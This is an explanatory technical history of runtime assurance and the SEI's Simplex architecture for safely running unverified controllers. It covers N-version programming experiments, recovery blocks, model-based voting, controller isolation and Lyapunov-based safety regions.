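# Simplex Architecture and Controller Sandboxing: The Origins of Runtime Assurance

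## Feedback control and software fault tolerance before 1990

Runtime assurance is a way of letting software that nobody has fully verified control a machine. The unverified program, called the complex controller, is capable but might cause harm. While the machine runs, a trusted decision module checks the machine's condition and switches control to a simpler, trusted safety controller before harm occurs. Engineers at the Software Engineering Institute (SEI), a research centre at Carnegie Mellon University, worked out this arrangement in the early 1990s and named it the Simplex architecture. Other groups later adapted it to aircraft, robots and drones. The architecture combines the older subjects of feedback control and software fault tolerance, the practice of keeping a service going despite mistakes in a program.

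### The control loop

A car's cruise control has all the basic parts of a feedback loop. The driver sets a speed, a sensor measures the actual speed, and a computer compares the two and adjusts the throttle to reduce the difference. The sensor then measures the new speed, and the cycle repeats. Control engineers call the physical system being controlled, here the car, the plant. The plant's state is the set of quantities that, together with the inputs, determine how it will move next. In cruise control the state is little more than the car's speed, while an aircraft's state includes its position, velocity, orientation and rates of rotation.

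A digital controller reads its sensors and issues a command at a fixed interval called the sampling period. Butler and Finelli (1991), in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, write that real-time programs usually run at 10 to 100 cycles per second, which is a sampling period of 10 to 100 milliseconds.

A loop is stable if the plant returns to the desired condition after a disturbance such as a hill. Suppose, to simplify, that the computer commands an acceleration of K times the speed error and holds it for one sampling period T. The next error then equals (1 − KT) times the current one. With K at 0.5 per second and T at 0.1 seconds, the error shrinks by 5 percent at every step and the car settles at the set speed. If T is 5 seconds, the multiplier becomes −1.5, so the car overshoots at every step and the error changes sign and grows by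 half. The longer sampling period makes the loop unstable even though the control rule is the same and every command pushes the car in the right direction.

Actuators, the devices that move the plant, also have limits. A car travelling at 30 metres per second whose brakes can slow it by at most 6 metres per second every second needs 75 metres to stop. If a wall is 50 metres ahead, no controller can prevent the crash by braking. A fallback controller is therefore useful only if it takes over while the car still has room to stop.

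### Verification, certification and the limits of testing

Verification means establishing that a program meets its specification, a written statement of what it must do. In *On the Engineering of Crucial Software*, Knight and Gregory (1983) reserved the word for mathematical proof, while many engineers also include testing and review. Certification is a regulator's formal acceptance that a system is safe enough to use, with stricter requirements where a failure could do more harm. The aviation software standard DO-178B, published in the 1990s, grades software by criticality, with Level A the highest. In *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns*, Sha describes a Level A autopilot that takes its steering commands from a flight guidance system too complex to be certified above Level C. The flight control system as a whole must still meet Level A.

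Testing cannot close that gap. A program with ten variables, each of which can take a thousand values, has 10³⁰ possible combinations, and testing them all at a billion per second would take some thirty trillion years. Engineers can instead sample the inputs and estimate a failure rate, but the rates that matter are extremely small. Butler and Finelli considered a requirement of one failure in a billion ten-hour missions. A system that just met it would run for about ten billion hours between failures, so on average it would take over a million years of testing one unit to see the first failure, or 114 years of testing ten thousand units at once.

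Fixing bugs as they appear and extrapolating the trend does not help much either. Butler and Finelli fitted such a trend to one program from an earlier experiment and found that 17 bugs would have to be removed before the program was reliable enough. Removing the last one would take 42 years of testing, even if the tests ran a thousand times faster than normal operation.

Testing also depends on somebody noticing a wrong output. Melliar-Smith (1983), in *Development of Software Fault-Tolerance Techniques*, a report for NASA, observed that in many system failures an earlier test had triggered the fault but nobody had recognised the error. Proof avoids the sampling problem but needs correct descriptions of the controlled equipment, the programming language and the computer. Testing, proof and fault tolerance all assume that the specification is right.

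### Copies, versions and recovery blocks

Engineers handled hardware failures effectively through replication. Three identical computers run the same program on the same inputs, and a voter passes on the majority output. When a component burns out in one machine, the other two outvote it. This works because components in separate housings, with separate power supplies, tend to fail at different times.

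Unlike a burnt-out component, a programming mistake is present in all three copies from the start. The same input triggers it in every copy, so the voter receives three matching wrong answers. Software faults of this kind were a practical concern by then. Knight and Gregory recount that one delayed the first launch of the Space Shuttle by two days.

Algirdas Avizienis and his group at the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA) began work on N-version programming in 1975. In this method, separate teams write N programs from the same specification without contacting each other, and a voter compares the results. The idea is much older. Avizienis (1990), in *Software Fault Tolerance*, quotes an 1834 article in which Dionysius Lardner recommended checking calculations by giving them to "separate and independent computers", meaning people.

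The case for the method rests on a calculation that assumes versions fail independently. If each of three versions has probability p of giving a wrong output on a single run, the probability that at least two fail together is 3p² − 2p³. Butler and Finelli set p at one in a million, which gives about three in a trillion per run, or roughly one in a hundred million over an hour at one run per second. Without independence, the hourly probability for the same three programs could be anywhere from zero to about one in a hundred.

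Pairs of independently written programs were in service by the mid-1980s. On the Airbus A310, two programs controlled the slats and flaps, and the system disconnected if their outputs differed by more than a set threshold for long enough. Swedish State Railways used a pair for signalling around Gothenburg and turned the lights red when the programs disagreed. Detecting a disagreement was enough in both cases because the train could stop and the aircraft could land using backup procedures.

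Voting is harder when the system has to keep running and the outputs are real numbers. Two correct programs that do their arithmetic differently seldom agree to the last digit, so the voter needs a tolerance. Knight and Gregory pointed out that a wide tolerance accepts failed versions and a narrow one rejects correct ones.

Randell (1975), in *System structure for software fault tolerance*, set out the other main technique, the recovery block, to handle design mistakes left in the software as well as hardware breakdowns. A recovery block contains a primary program, one or more alternates, and an acceptance test. The computer saves the values it would need to undo the primary's work, runs the primary, and tests the result. If the result passes, the computer moves on. If the result fails, or the primary crashes or overruns its time limit, the computer restores the saved values and runs the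 next alternate. If every alternate fails, the whole block fails, and any enclosing block attempts its own recovery.

Melliar-Smith illustrates acceptance tests with sorting. The test checks that the list is in order and that its sum has not changed. Checking the sum takes less computation than checking that the items are the same, but it is a weaker check, because a faulty routine that turned 2 and 4 into 3 and 3 would pass.

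In a recovery block, the quality of the acceptance test matters more than the number of alternates. If a program errs with probability f and the test misses an error with probability g, a single block lets a wrong result through with probability about gf, and adding a third or fourth alternate barely changes that. This estimate assumes that the programs and the test fail independently, which Melliar-Smith doubted for flight control. Rigorous validation removes the faults that such a test could detect, so the remaining faults are likely to escape the acceptance test too. Melliar-Smith concluded that recovery blocks alone could not deliver the reliability that flight control requires.

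Melliar-Smith saw more promise in a use that NASA staff had suggested. An aircraft manufacturer could develop a simple flight-control program and an acceptance test, validate both at great expense, and keep them permanently. Improved versions, with a smoother ride or better fuel economy, would be used only as the primary program. The Simplex architecture adopted a similar division of labour a decade later, but the earlier scheme still relied on a test of the program's output. It also relied on rollback, which can restore a computer's variables but not an aircraft's earlier position.

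### The Knight and Leveson experiment

Until the mid-1980s, researchers had not settled whether separately written programs fail independently. Knight and Leveson tested this in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986). Twenty-seven students, nine at the University of Virginia and eighteen at the University of California, Irvine, each wrote a Pascal program from the same specification. The program had to apply fifteen geometric conditions to radar data to decide whether to launch an interceptor missile, and every run produced 241 true-or-false results.

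Each program had to pass 200 random test cases to enter the experiment. Each got a different set, because a common set would have filtered out common mistakes. All 27 programs then ran on one million random inputs, and a run counted as a failure if any of the 241 results differed from those of a heavily tested reference program. Knight and Leveson estimated that one million inputs represented about twenty years of use, assuming that something unusual appears on the radar every ten minutes.

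Individually, the programs were good. Six never failed, and 23 were right on more than 99.9 percent of the inputs. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 inputs, about ten times the roughly 126 expected from their individual failure rates if they had failed independently. On two inputs, eight programs failed at once.

Some of the shared faults arose because several students misunderstood the same thing. Four assumed that comparing the cosines of two angles is the same as comparing the angles, which is not true at limited numerical precision. More than one forgot that three points lie on a straight line when the angle between them is 180 degrees as well as when it is zero. The students' backgrounds made little visible difference. The most experienced real-time programmer in the group, who had worked at the Jet Propulsion Laboratory, wrote a program with several faults that also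 appeared in other students' programs.

Avizienis rejected the result, arguing that separately written programs count as N-version programming only if they are produced under strict isolation rules, with a coordinating team that answers every question in writing and a specification that calls for diversity. By this standard, the experiment had measured a "casual programming process" and "classroom programmers". Avizienis and former students also pointed to a UCLA project in which teams wrote six versions of an aircraft landing program in six languages. The teams removed 82 faults before acceptance, and only one pair of these faults was identical.

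Knight and Leveson, in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* (1990), answered that they had followed Avizienis's own published method, isolating the programmers and handling their questions by email. Some of the programmers worked 3,000 miles apart, and every correlated failure involved programs from both universities. They also argued that identical faults were the wrong thing to count, because different faults can make two programs fail on the same input. The UCLA project had not tested for such shared failures. Its 64-page specification prescribed many of the algorithms, which they thought left the six programs little room to differ.

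The stronger evidence came from *An experimental evaluation of software redundancy as a strategy for improving reliability*, a study led by David Eckhardt of NASA's Langley Research Center. Four universities produced its 20 programs by a method close to the one used at UCLA, and one of the critics, John Kelly, took part. Its results were also inconsistent with independent failures. The critics may still have been right that better discipline reduces shared failures, but nobody had run a controlled comparison of development methods.

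Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026), in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, repeated Knight and Leveson's 1986 experiment using the original specification and 48 programs written by AI coding agents. They counted 429 coincident failures, compared with the 115 expected if the programs failed independently. They trace many of these failures to hard or ambiguous passages in the specification. Knight and Leveson had thought that ambiguity played no part in the shared faults they found.

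None of this makes voting useless. In all three experiments, groups of three programs failed less often on average than single programs. The figures for the first two are those in Knight and Leveson's reply:

| Experiment | Programs | Test inputs | Average failure rate, one program | Average failure rate, three with voting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knight and Leveson | 27 | 1,000,000 | 0.0007 | 0.00004 |
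| NASA | 20 | 921,000 | 0.006 | 0.0002 |
| Ron and colleagues | 48 | 1,000,000 | 0.00039 | 0.00013 |

The gain is real but far smaller than the theory predicts. For the 1986 programs, independence would have put the last figure at about one in a million, roughly one-fortieth of the observed rate. The gain also falls far short of the US Federal Aviation Administration's requirement that failures of critical airliner systems be "extremely improbable", which in practice means no more than one in a billion hours. Butler and Finelli added that no experiment could show independence at that level. If coincident errors occurred once in ten million hours, a hundred years of testing would probably reveal none, yet the failure rate would still be a hundred times the permitted maximum.

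### Why control commands are hard to check

A recovery block avoids the need for a majority, but it requires an acceptance test, which is often impossible to write for control. A program can check that a list is sorted in one pass, but it is much less clear what it could check about a command to open the throttle to 40 percent. Many other settings would also work, and two good controllers will often choose different ones, so a disagreement does not prove that either is wrong. A test that checked whether each command pushed the speed in the right direction would pass every command from the unstable cruise control with the five-second sampling period.

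Sha, who worked on Simplex and later argued for using simplicity to control complexity, said that there may be no way to determine whether a complex controller's command meets its specification. However, the system can often determine what state the command would lead to. If the plant could still recover its stability from that state, the command is safe to execute, even if nobody can tell whether it is correct.

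## 1992 to 1997: analytic redundancy and the first Simplex architecture

Many factories and military systems of the early 1990s ran on outdated computers and programs because replacing them was risky. Sha, Rajkumar and Gagliardi illustrated this problem with two industry anecdotes in *A Software Architecture for Dependable and Evolvable Industrial Computing Systems* (1995).

In one of them, a research department found a better way to run a production process. It needed only a small change in the order of the steps and new target values for the main variables, and it significantly improved yield and quality on a pilot plant. The main plant never adopted it. The industrial computers that ran its valves and sensors held several hundred lines of code, and the technician who wrote it had left the company. The last attempt to modify the code had stopped the whole process and cost thousands of dollars,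 so the line manager persuaded management that the improvement would not pay.

The other factory had control computers from five vendors, each with its own programming interface and communication protocol. When an old machine failed, the best replacement came from yet another vendor. Nobody could predict how the new machine would affect the timing of the rest of the system. Engineers had to test it at length while the factory stood idle, and integration cost several times the price of the machine.

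Sha and colleagues thought caution like the line manager's was entirely reasonable. Existing systems could not tolerate a mistake in a new component, so any error in an upgrade reached the production line. The SEI team wanted engineers to be able to replace programs and computers while the plant kept running, without a faulty replacement doing harm.

*Evolving dependable real-time systems* (Sha, Rajkumar and Gagliardi, 1996) is a revision of the report for an aerospace conference. Its motive is now the use of commercial off-the-shelf components, which keep costs down but change when the vendor decides. A buyer has to accept the new versions, bugs included, or end up with an outdated system.

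### Origins in radar and laboratory control

Sha and Rajkumar came to this problem from real-time scheduling, the study of how several programs can share a processor and all finish on time. They worked with two Carnegie Mellon colleagues, the statistician John Lehoczky and the electrical engineer Marc Bodson. The Office of Naval Research funded the early experiments and shared the cost of the 1995 work with the National Institute of Standards and Technology and the SEI.

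The name Simplex goes back at least to a 1991 workshop paper by Sha, Lehoczky and Bodson. The 1995 report does not explain the choice, but the name probably comes from fault-tolerant computing, where engineers commonly call a single, unreplicated machine simplex, as opposed to a duplex pair. It has nothing to do with the simplex algorithm of linear programming.

*Real-Time Fault Tolerant Computer Systems* (Lehoczky, Sha and colleagues, 1993), a progress report to the Navy, already described the method as using simplicity to control complexity. A simple, well-tested program took over if its checks indicated that the complex one was misbehaving or that the system was near a state from which no action could recover it.

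One intended application was airborne radar, which members of the team discussed in a 1992 paper. A tracking program has to decide which new radar echo belongs to which aircraft. The crudest methods, called nearest-neighbour, assign each echo to the nearest expected position, while more sophisticated ones weigh many possible assignments at once. Only nearest-neighbour methods were used in the field, because users feared faulty software in the others. The team planned to run a sophisticated tracker and use a simple one to check whether it was failing. MITRE, a research contractor collaborating on the project, ran into the difficulty the line manager had feared when modifying the tracking code of the AWACS radar aircraft took far longer than expected. It planned to switch to a simulation.

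*Control reconfiguration in the presence of software failures* (Bodson, Lehoczky and colleagues, 1993) describes a laboratory system in which a controller tilts a beam to keep a rolling ball in position. The system detected faults by measuring how well and how safely the controller managed the ball.

In these experiments, the decision logic was very sensitive to sensor noise, because the ball's velocity has a nonlinear effect on whether the controller can still recover the ball. The team added an observer, a program that estimates quantities such as velocity from noisy readings and a model of the plant. The better estimates let the system operate over a much larger range of states.

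The team also split the simple program in two. A safety controller now only recovered the plant from unsafe states, while a separate baseline controller gave reliable but unexceptional performance in normal operation. Lehoczky and colleagues built a complex controller that used fuzzy logic and planned another that used a neural network. Engineers had kept such fuzzy-logic controllers out of critical, unstable systems because nobody could predict their behaviour over a wide range of conditions. A trusted fallback allowed engineers to use them without having to make those predictions.

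### The upgrade paradox and analytic redundancy

Engineers usually protected critical systems with majority voting among identical computers, which made upgrades harder. Suppose three computers vote on the voltage for a motor, and engineers install a better program on one of them. The upgrade has no effect, because the two old copies outvote the new program whenever it commands a different voltage. If the engineers install the new program on two computers instead, it wins every vote, even when it is wrong. Sha and colleagues called this the upgrade paradox.

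The paradox arises because the voter treats any difference as a fault, but a controller has to behave differently to be an improvement. Using different programs does not help if they must still produce the same output. Sha and colleagues called this functional redundancy and gave the example of programs that solve the same set of linear equations by different methods.

They proposed analytic redundancy instead. Two components are analytically redundant if both satisfy a stated set of requirements, even if their outputs differ. An airliner's oxygen masks are analytically redundant to its pressurised cabin because both can supply the oxygen passengers need to survive, although the masks are less comfortable. Control engineers already used the term in fault detection, where a mathematical model lets them check one sensor against others. It appears in the title of *Analytic redundancy and the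 design of robust failure detection systems*, a 1982 report from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology.

Sha and colleagues expressed the requirements for a control system as a consistency model, a set of constraints on what an outside observer can see. The model covers the controller's inputs, its outputs and the state of the plant, but not the programs' internal variables, so two controllers with quite different designs can satisfy it. The controllers don't need identical inputs, since each can sample the plant for itself.

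Constraints on outputs are optional but can be useful. When the plant is far from its target, any reasonable controller will drive it hard towards that target, so a new controller's commands should resemble those of a trusted one, and a large discrepancy is a warning sign. Near the target, the two may legitimately differ.

The most important constraints concern the plant. Sha and colleagues divided its states into three classes. Mishap states involve damage or injury, operational states are those the plant must pass through to do its job, and hazardous states are those in between. For a pendulum balancing on a moving cart, the operational states might be those in which the rod is nearly upright and the cart well inside its track. A fallen rod would be a mishap, and a rod that leans too far but can still be caught would be a hazard. Leaving the operational states triggers the safety device,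 much as excessive current trips a circuit breaker before the wiring burns.

The safety margin is the shortest distance between the operational states and the mishap states. When states are discrete, it is the smallest number of hazardous states the system must pass through before a mishap. A childproof medicine cap adds one such state, because the user has to push the cap down before it will turn.

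Distance alone is a poor guide to safety when the plant is moving. A car 50 metres from a wall can stop in time at walking pace but not at 30 metres per second. The margin must also account for velocity and for what the safety controller can do. The 1993 criterion, nearness to a state from which no action can recover the plant, came closer to this than the 1995 definition. Neither report gave a general method for calculating the boundary, but the SEI worked one out later in the decade.

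### Model-based voting

Once the requirements apply to the plant, a group of computers no longer has to vote on commands. In what Sha and colleagues called model-based voting, one computer (the leader) controls the plant, and the others (the voters) check whether the leader keeps to the consistency model. If a majority of the voters find a violation, they replace the leader with one of the voters.

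This resolves the upgrade paradox. Engineers can install a new program on one computer and make that computer the leader. If the program controls the plant better, the improvement takes effect at once, even though the other two computers would have issued different commands. If the program drives the plant outside the permitted states, the other two remove that computer as leader.

If a violation becomes detectable at time t, the group removes the leader no later than t + 2Tmax, where Tmax is the longest sampling period that any of the computers uses. The limit is two periods because a voter may have read its sensors just before the violation. It then waits up to one period for the next reading, and its calculation may take until the end of the following period. With a sampling period of 20 milliseconds, the limit is 40 milliseconds, in which a car at 30 metres per second travels 1.2 metres.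 The computers do not need synchronised clocks or equal sampling periods, and synchronising them would not shorten the worst case.

The 2Tmax period starts when the violation becomes detectable, which may be long after the bug first had an effect. The safety margin must therefore be wide enough for the plant to drift for another 2Tmax and still be recoverable.

Sha and colleagues also stated that a group of three computers can tolerate any number of errors in the complex controller's software, as well as active failures and malicious interference in any one computer. The group can tolerate one corrupted computer because one computer leads and the other two must both vote to replace it. A corrupted voter therefore cannot remove a sound leader alone, and two sound voters can remove a corrupted leader. If the leader fails, the other two computers continue as a duplex pair, with one in control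 and the other on standby, but the pair is not guaranteed to tolerate malicious interference.

The group can tolerate "any number of errors" in the complex controller, which may seem surprising given the failure rates of N-version programming. It can do so because it does not need that controller to be correct. It depends instead on the consistency model, the sensors and the trusted fallback software. All three computers use the same consistency model, so a mistake in it would cause errors in all of them, just as a mistake in a shared specification can cause errors in programs written by separate teams.

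### Isolating the complex controller

A fallback controller is useless if the program it guards against can overwrite its memory, bypass it or keep it from running. Much of the 1995 design is meant to prevent this on an ordinary computer.

The building block is the replacement unit, which consists of one or more running programs with a standard communication interface, so that another unit can take its place. Each part of the plant has a module made of several units. Application units do the module's work and include the complex controller. A management unit handles upgrades and software faults. If the equipment cannot stop safely, the module also has a safety unit, which contains the safety controller.

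Application units can communicate only with one another and with the safety unit. Everything that leaves the module, which may include motor commands, goes through the safety unit. In that case, the complex controller sends a proposed voltage to the safety unit, which alone can apply it. Without this restriction, a faulty program could keep driving the motor after the safety unit tried to take over.

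Each module also normally runs in one or more address spaces of its own, which are areas of memory that the computer keeps separate. So if the complex controller writes to the wrong location, it damages only its own data.

Timing needs a different kind of protection, because a program stuck in an infinite loop can occupy the processor while the pendulum falls, even if it never writes a wrong value. Simplex deals with this through rate monotonic scheduling, which gives higher priority to tasks that run more often. Each task needs a share of the processor equal to its worst-case computation time divided by its period. If the shares of n independent tasks add up to less than n(2^(1/n) − 1), every task will always meet its deadline. This threshold is about 83 percent for two tasks and 78 percent for three, and it never falls below 69 percent.

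Suppose a safety unit needs 2 milliseconds in every 20, a complex controller needs 8 in every 20, and a program that plans movements needs 40 in every 200. They use 10, 40 and 20 percent of the processor's time. The total, 70 percent, is below the threshold for three tasks, so all three will finish on time.

The calculation holds only if the complex controller finishes within 8 milliseconds, which nobody has verified. Sha and colleagues offered two remedies. The operating system can track the processor time each application unit uses and compare it with the unit's allowance, which adds some overhead. Alternatively, engineers can give every safety unit on the processor a higher priority than every application unit. A controller stuck in a loop then cannot delay the safety unit, although it may still delay programs with lower priority than its own.

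The second remedy can conflict with the rate monotonic rule, which gives a safety unit lower priority than the complex controller if the unit runs less often. Raising the unit's priority then makes the controller wait, which is called priority inversion. The wait is bounded, so engineers can add its maximum length to the controller's computation time and check the total again.

In *Designing for evolvability*, Gagliardi, Rajkumar and Sha (1996) built replaceable units and protected modules, which they called cells, on a real-time testbed so that engineers could extend a certified module without endangering its existing functions, even if the extension failed in unexpected ways. They concluded that only an operating system that enforces both resource reservations and communication rights could guarantee this protection. The single-computer version of Simplex therefore depended on the operating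 system as well as on the safety controller and the decision module.

### Replacing a controller while it runs

Switching abruptly from one controller to another can jolt the plant even if both are sound. Many controllers keep a running total of past errors, for example, and a new one that starts from zero may issue a very different command from the one it replaces. Sha and colleagues therefore carried out a replacement in four stages:

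1. The system creates the new unit alongside the old one.
2. It supplies the new unit with current inputs and any state information it needs. The new unit starts calculating, and the system monitors its output but does not use it.
3. The upgrade manager waits until the new output has converged or come into step with the old.
4. The manager turns off the old unit's output and turns on the new one's. It can then delete the old unit.

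Some upgrades involve several units that must change together, perhaps on different computers. The system waits until all the new units have settled, then switches to them at the same time, or as close to it as the computers' clocks allow. If any switch fails, the system can go back to the old units and abandon the upgrade.

The waiting period catches a controller that crashes, produces wild values or has not finished starting up. It cannot establish that the controller is stable, because the old controller is still driving the plant. For example, while another controller holds the car at the set speed, the error is close to zero, and the unstable cruise control with the five-second sampling period correctly commands almost no acceleration. It would pass the third stage and begin to overshoot only after it had taken over and a hill disturbed the speed. The safety unit must therefore keep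 monitoring the new controller after the replacement is complete.

The architecture also lets engineers relax some of this supervision as they gain confidence. A new component might start out with built-in safety checks and detailed monitoring, which slow it down, and engineers could later remove some of them without changing the component's own code. Sha and colleagues gave no rule for deciding when to do this, and Butler and Finelli's calculations about testing suggest that a record of trouble-free operation would be weak grounds for it in the most critical systems.

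### The pendulum demonstrations

The SEI first showed its prototypes in public in August 1993, and by 1995 it had two versions to show visitors. In the simpler one, a personal computer balanced an inverted pendulum, a rod that falls over unless the cart beneath it keeps moving to hold it up. Audience members could rewrite the control program while the pendulum was balancing and insert any bugs they liked. Sha and colleagues reported that such changes could improve the control but not degrade it.

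The other version used three computers and model-based voting. It let visitors change one computer's hardware and system software as well as its control program. According to Sha and colleagues, nothing that happened on that computer could degrade control, even if an attacker had root privileges, which give complete command of the machine.

These were better tests than a rehearsed demonstration because the handover had to work with real sensors and a real motor, and against faults that its designers had not chosen. If the pendulum had fallen even once, it would have refuted the claim in front of an audience.

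Keeping the pendulum up cannot prove the claim, though, because an audience can try only a tiny fraction of the possible bugs. Sha and colleagues did not report how many changes people made or what kinds. The 1993 progress report described a planned experiment to determine systematically which software errors analytic redundancy would cover, but the 1995 report contains no such results. Its general claims rest on the design and on proofs about the voting protocol, which assume that the trusted parts are correct.

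On the single computer, visitors attacked only the application software, so the demonstration did not test what would happen if the safety controller or the operating system had a fault. The pendulum was also a convenient plant because it is small, control engineers understand it thoroughly, and its failure is obvious and harmless. Industry faced the harder question of whether engineers could write an equally dependable safety controller for a chemical process or an aircraft. The SEI went on to more demanding prototypes. The institute's *A Technical History of the SEI* (2016) lists a diving control system for the Navy and a study of F-16 manoeuvres on a simulator.

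### What practitioners wanted

Two factory anecdotes were weak evidence that upgrades were a general problem. In April 1997 the SEI invited 27 people from 20 organisations, including eight of its own staff, to discuss how engineers upgraded critical systems in practice. Gluch and Weinstock (1997) summarised the discussions in *Workshop on the State of the Practice in Dependably Upgrading Critical Systems*.

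Gluch and Weinstock opened with two recent failures. The Ariane 5 rocket destroyed itself 39 seconds after launch because software based partly on Ariane 4's could not handle the new rocket's higher velocities. In August 1996, the internet provider America Online lost service for about 19 hours after installing new software during scheduled maintenance. They also cited estimates that changes to existing software account for 40 to 70 percent of its lifetime cost.

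Workshop participants reported that most systems are built without considering later upgrades. They wanted managers to have cost models for deciding whether an upgrade was worthwhile, and engineers to have tools for tracing which components a change would affect. Users of off-the-shelf components complained that they could not see inside a component and had to look for unannounced changes as well as advertised ones. Above all, participants wanted to avoid recertifying an entire system whenever one part changed. They had only partial answers, such as giving components fewer connections so that engineers had less to retest.

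The group on online upgrades said the supporting software should start the new version, transfer data to it, enable its outputs, then disable and remove the old one. These steps are close to Simplex's four-stage replacement, but Gagliardi was in that group and Sha was in the one on off-the-shelf components, so the resemblance is hardly independent support for their design. Walter Heimerdinger of Honeywell chaired the online group, which also included Marc Pitarys of the Air Force's Wright Laboratory.

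Participants in the same group recognized that running old and new versions together takes extra memory, processor time and network capacity, so they thought online upgrades made sense only for systems that had to keep running. They also wanted a reliable way to return to the old version if an upgrade failed, which can be difficult if the new version has converted the data to a form the old one cannot read. This is less of a problem for control systems, because a controller can recover much of what it needs by measuring the plant again.

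Participants advised engineers to test an upgrade before it went live, "or at least the recovery mechanism". Simplex depends on the second option.

### Inconsistent configurations

The pendulum had one controller to replace. Larger systems have several, and a switch that is safe for one can cause trouble in another. Feiler and Li studied this problem in *Consistency in Dynamic Reconfiguration*, with funding from the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency.

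Their example was an SEI prototype in which two inverted pendulums carried a rod between them on their tips. Each pendulum had its own controller, and a coordinator sent both controllers target positions to keep the pendulums aligned. Each of these three components had a safety, a baseline and an upgrade variant, giving 27 possible combinations.

The safety variant of a pendulum controller keeps its pendulum upright but ignores commands to move it. If one controller switches to its safety variant while the coordinator is still running normally, the coordinator continues to send target positions to both pendulums, but only one moves to them. The pendulums drift out of line even though each component is working as designed. A combination is therefore inconsistent if it pairs a baseline or upgrade coordinator with at least one safety controller. This rule alone makes 10 of the 27 combinations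 inconsistent.

Basic Simplex would detect the misalignment only after it had appeared. The coordinator would then switch to its safety variant and try to realign the pendulums. Feiler and Li proposed identifying the inconsistent combinations in advance, so that as soon as one controller fell back, the system could look up a consistent combination and move to it, in this case by having the healthy pendulum follow the recovering one.

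To find these combinations, developers describe what each variant requires and what it guarantees. The baseline pendulum controller, for instance, needs a sensor reading every 20 milliseconds and a new target every 200. Successive targets may be at most 5 centimetres apart, and no target may lie within 10 centimetres of the limit of travel. An analysis program follows the connections between components and checks whether each requirement has a matching guarantee. It can also estimate which other components a proposed change would affect, one of the capabilities the workshop participants had asked for.

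The switches cannot all happen at the same instant because components run at different rates. Feiler and Li relied on the plant responding slowly enough to tolerate a brief mismatch. They also assumed the developers' descriptions were accurate, and left Simplex's monitoring to catch any errors the analysis missed.

They also assumed that the system is consistent when every component runs its safety variant. Every other configuration falls back to this one, but in the two-pendulum system it is not obviously safe for the rod. Because both controllers ignore instructions in this configuration, the coordinator cannot realign the pendulums, which can drift far enough apart to drop the rod even while both stay upright.

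## 1998 to 2000: calculating when the safety controller must take over

The SEI's 1995 design called for a margin between normal operation and a mishap, but it gave engineers no general way to calculate one. A very wide margin would keep the plant safe, but the complex controller would hardly ever run.

Seto, Krogh and colleagues (1998), in *Dynamic control system upgrade using the Simplex architecture*, based the decision about when the safety controller must take over on the plant's motion. The plant's state is a point whose coordinates are the state variables, and this point traces a path through the state space as the plant moves. Seto and colleagues used these paths to detect faults and derived the logic that picks a controller in every sampling period.

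Ideally, the decision module would accept a command whenever the safety controller could still recover the plant afterwards, but checking this is hard. *Verified Switched Control System Design using Real-Time Hybrid Systems Reachability* (Bak, Johnson and colleagues, 2014) considers simulating the safety controller from every point on a grid and storing the results. With 100 divisions per variable, a pendulum on a cart, which has four state variables, needs 100 million simulations, which take less than two minutes at a microsecond each. A plant with eleven variables needs 10²² simulations, which would take 317 million years at the same speed. Even then, the real state would usually lie between grid points.

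The SEI's method instead uses algebra to find a region of the state space that the plant provably never leaves under the safety controller. The complex controller may run as long as the plant stays inside that region.

### Safety regions from Lyapunov functions

Suppose a cart runs on a straight track and must stay within 1 metre of the centre. Its state is its position x₁, in metres, and its velocity x₂, in metres per second. The motor sets the acceleration u, which can be at most 2 metres per second squared in either direction. The cart therefore obeys dx₁/dt = x₂ and dx₂/dt = u. The safety controller is u = −x₁ − 2x₂, which pushes the cart towards the centre and resists its motion.

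As with the car approaching a wall, safety depends on velocity as well as position. A Lyapunov function combines the two into one number. For this cart and controller, a suitable one is

V = 1.5x₁² + x₁x₂ + 0.5x₂².

V is zero when the cart rests at the centre and positive in every other state, because it can also be written as x₁² + 0.5(x₁ + x₂)². While the safety controller is driving, V changes at the rate −(x₁² + x₂²), so it falls until the cart comes to rest. The textbook *Underactuated Robotics* compares this to the energy of a pendulum, which never increases unless something pushes the pendulum.

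States with the same value of V form an ellipse on a graph of velocity against position. Under the safety controller, the state cannot leave any of these ellipses, because V would have to rise for the state to cross the border. Engineers have to pick an ellipse that lies within the limits of the track and the motor.

The track allows V to be as large as 1, because V is never less than x₁² and the cart therefore stays within 1 metre of the centre. The motor is more restrictive. The safety controller's command can be as large as 3√V, which stays within the motor's limit of 2 only if V is at most 4/9. Above that value, the controller might command more acceleration than the motor can supply, and the cart would then no longer follow the equations used to prove that V falls. The safety region is therefore the set of states with V at most 4/9, and from any of them the safety controller keeps the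 cart within 0.67 metres of the centre.

The same reasoning works for any plant that obeys the linear equation dx/dt = Ax + Bu, where x is a column of state variables, u is a column of commands, and A and B are matrices of constants. The safety controller is u = Kx, where K is a matrix of gains. The Lyapunov function is V(x) = xᵀPx, where xᵀ is x written as a row and P is a symmetric matrix of coefficients. For the cart, the rows of P are (1.5, 0.5) and (0.5, 0.5).

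Under the safety controller, V changes at the rate xᵀ[(A + BK)ᵀP + P(A + BK)]x. Engineers can set the bracketed expression equal to a matrix that guarantees V will fall, such as minus the identity matrix, and solve for P. The resulting equation is called the Lyapunov equation, and for the cart it is three linear equations in three unknowns. With more than two state variables, the ellipse becomes an ellipsoid. In *Emergency-Brake Simplex* (Shen and Wang, 2025), the controller's target sets the ellipsoid's centre, P sets its shape and orientation, and the state at the moment of takeover sets its size.

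### Checking a command before using it

The complex controller's command drives the motor for a whole sampling period before the decision module can intervene again, so a safe present state is not enough to justify handing over control. Suppose the period is 0.1 seconds and the cart is at x₁ = 0.4 and x₂ = 0.3, moving outwards. V is 0.405, so the state is inside the region.

The complex controller now proposes u = 2, full acceleration outwards. After 0.1 seconds, the position would be 0.4 + 0.03 + 0.01 = 0.44 and the velocity 0.3 + 0.2 = 0.5. V would be 0.635, well outside the region. The decision module must therefore reject the command, even though the present state is safe, and apply the safety controller's command instead, which is −1 at this point. That takes the cart to a position of 0.425 and a velocity of 0.2, and V drops to 0.376.

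This close to the border, the decision module would reject even a command to coast, because V would reach 0.451. It would accept only commands that brake the cart at 0.09 metres per second squared or more. These calculations do not depend on how the complex controller computed its command.

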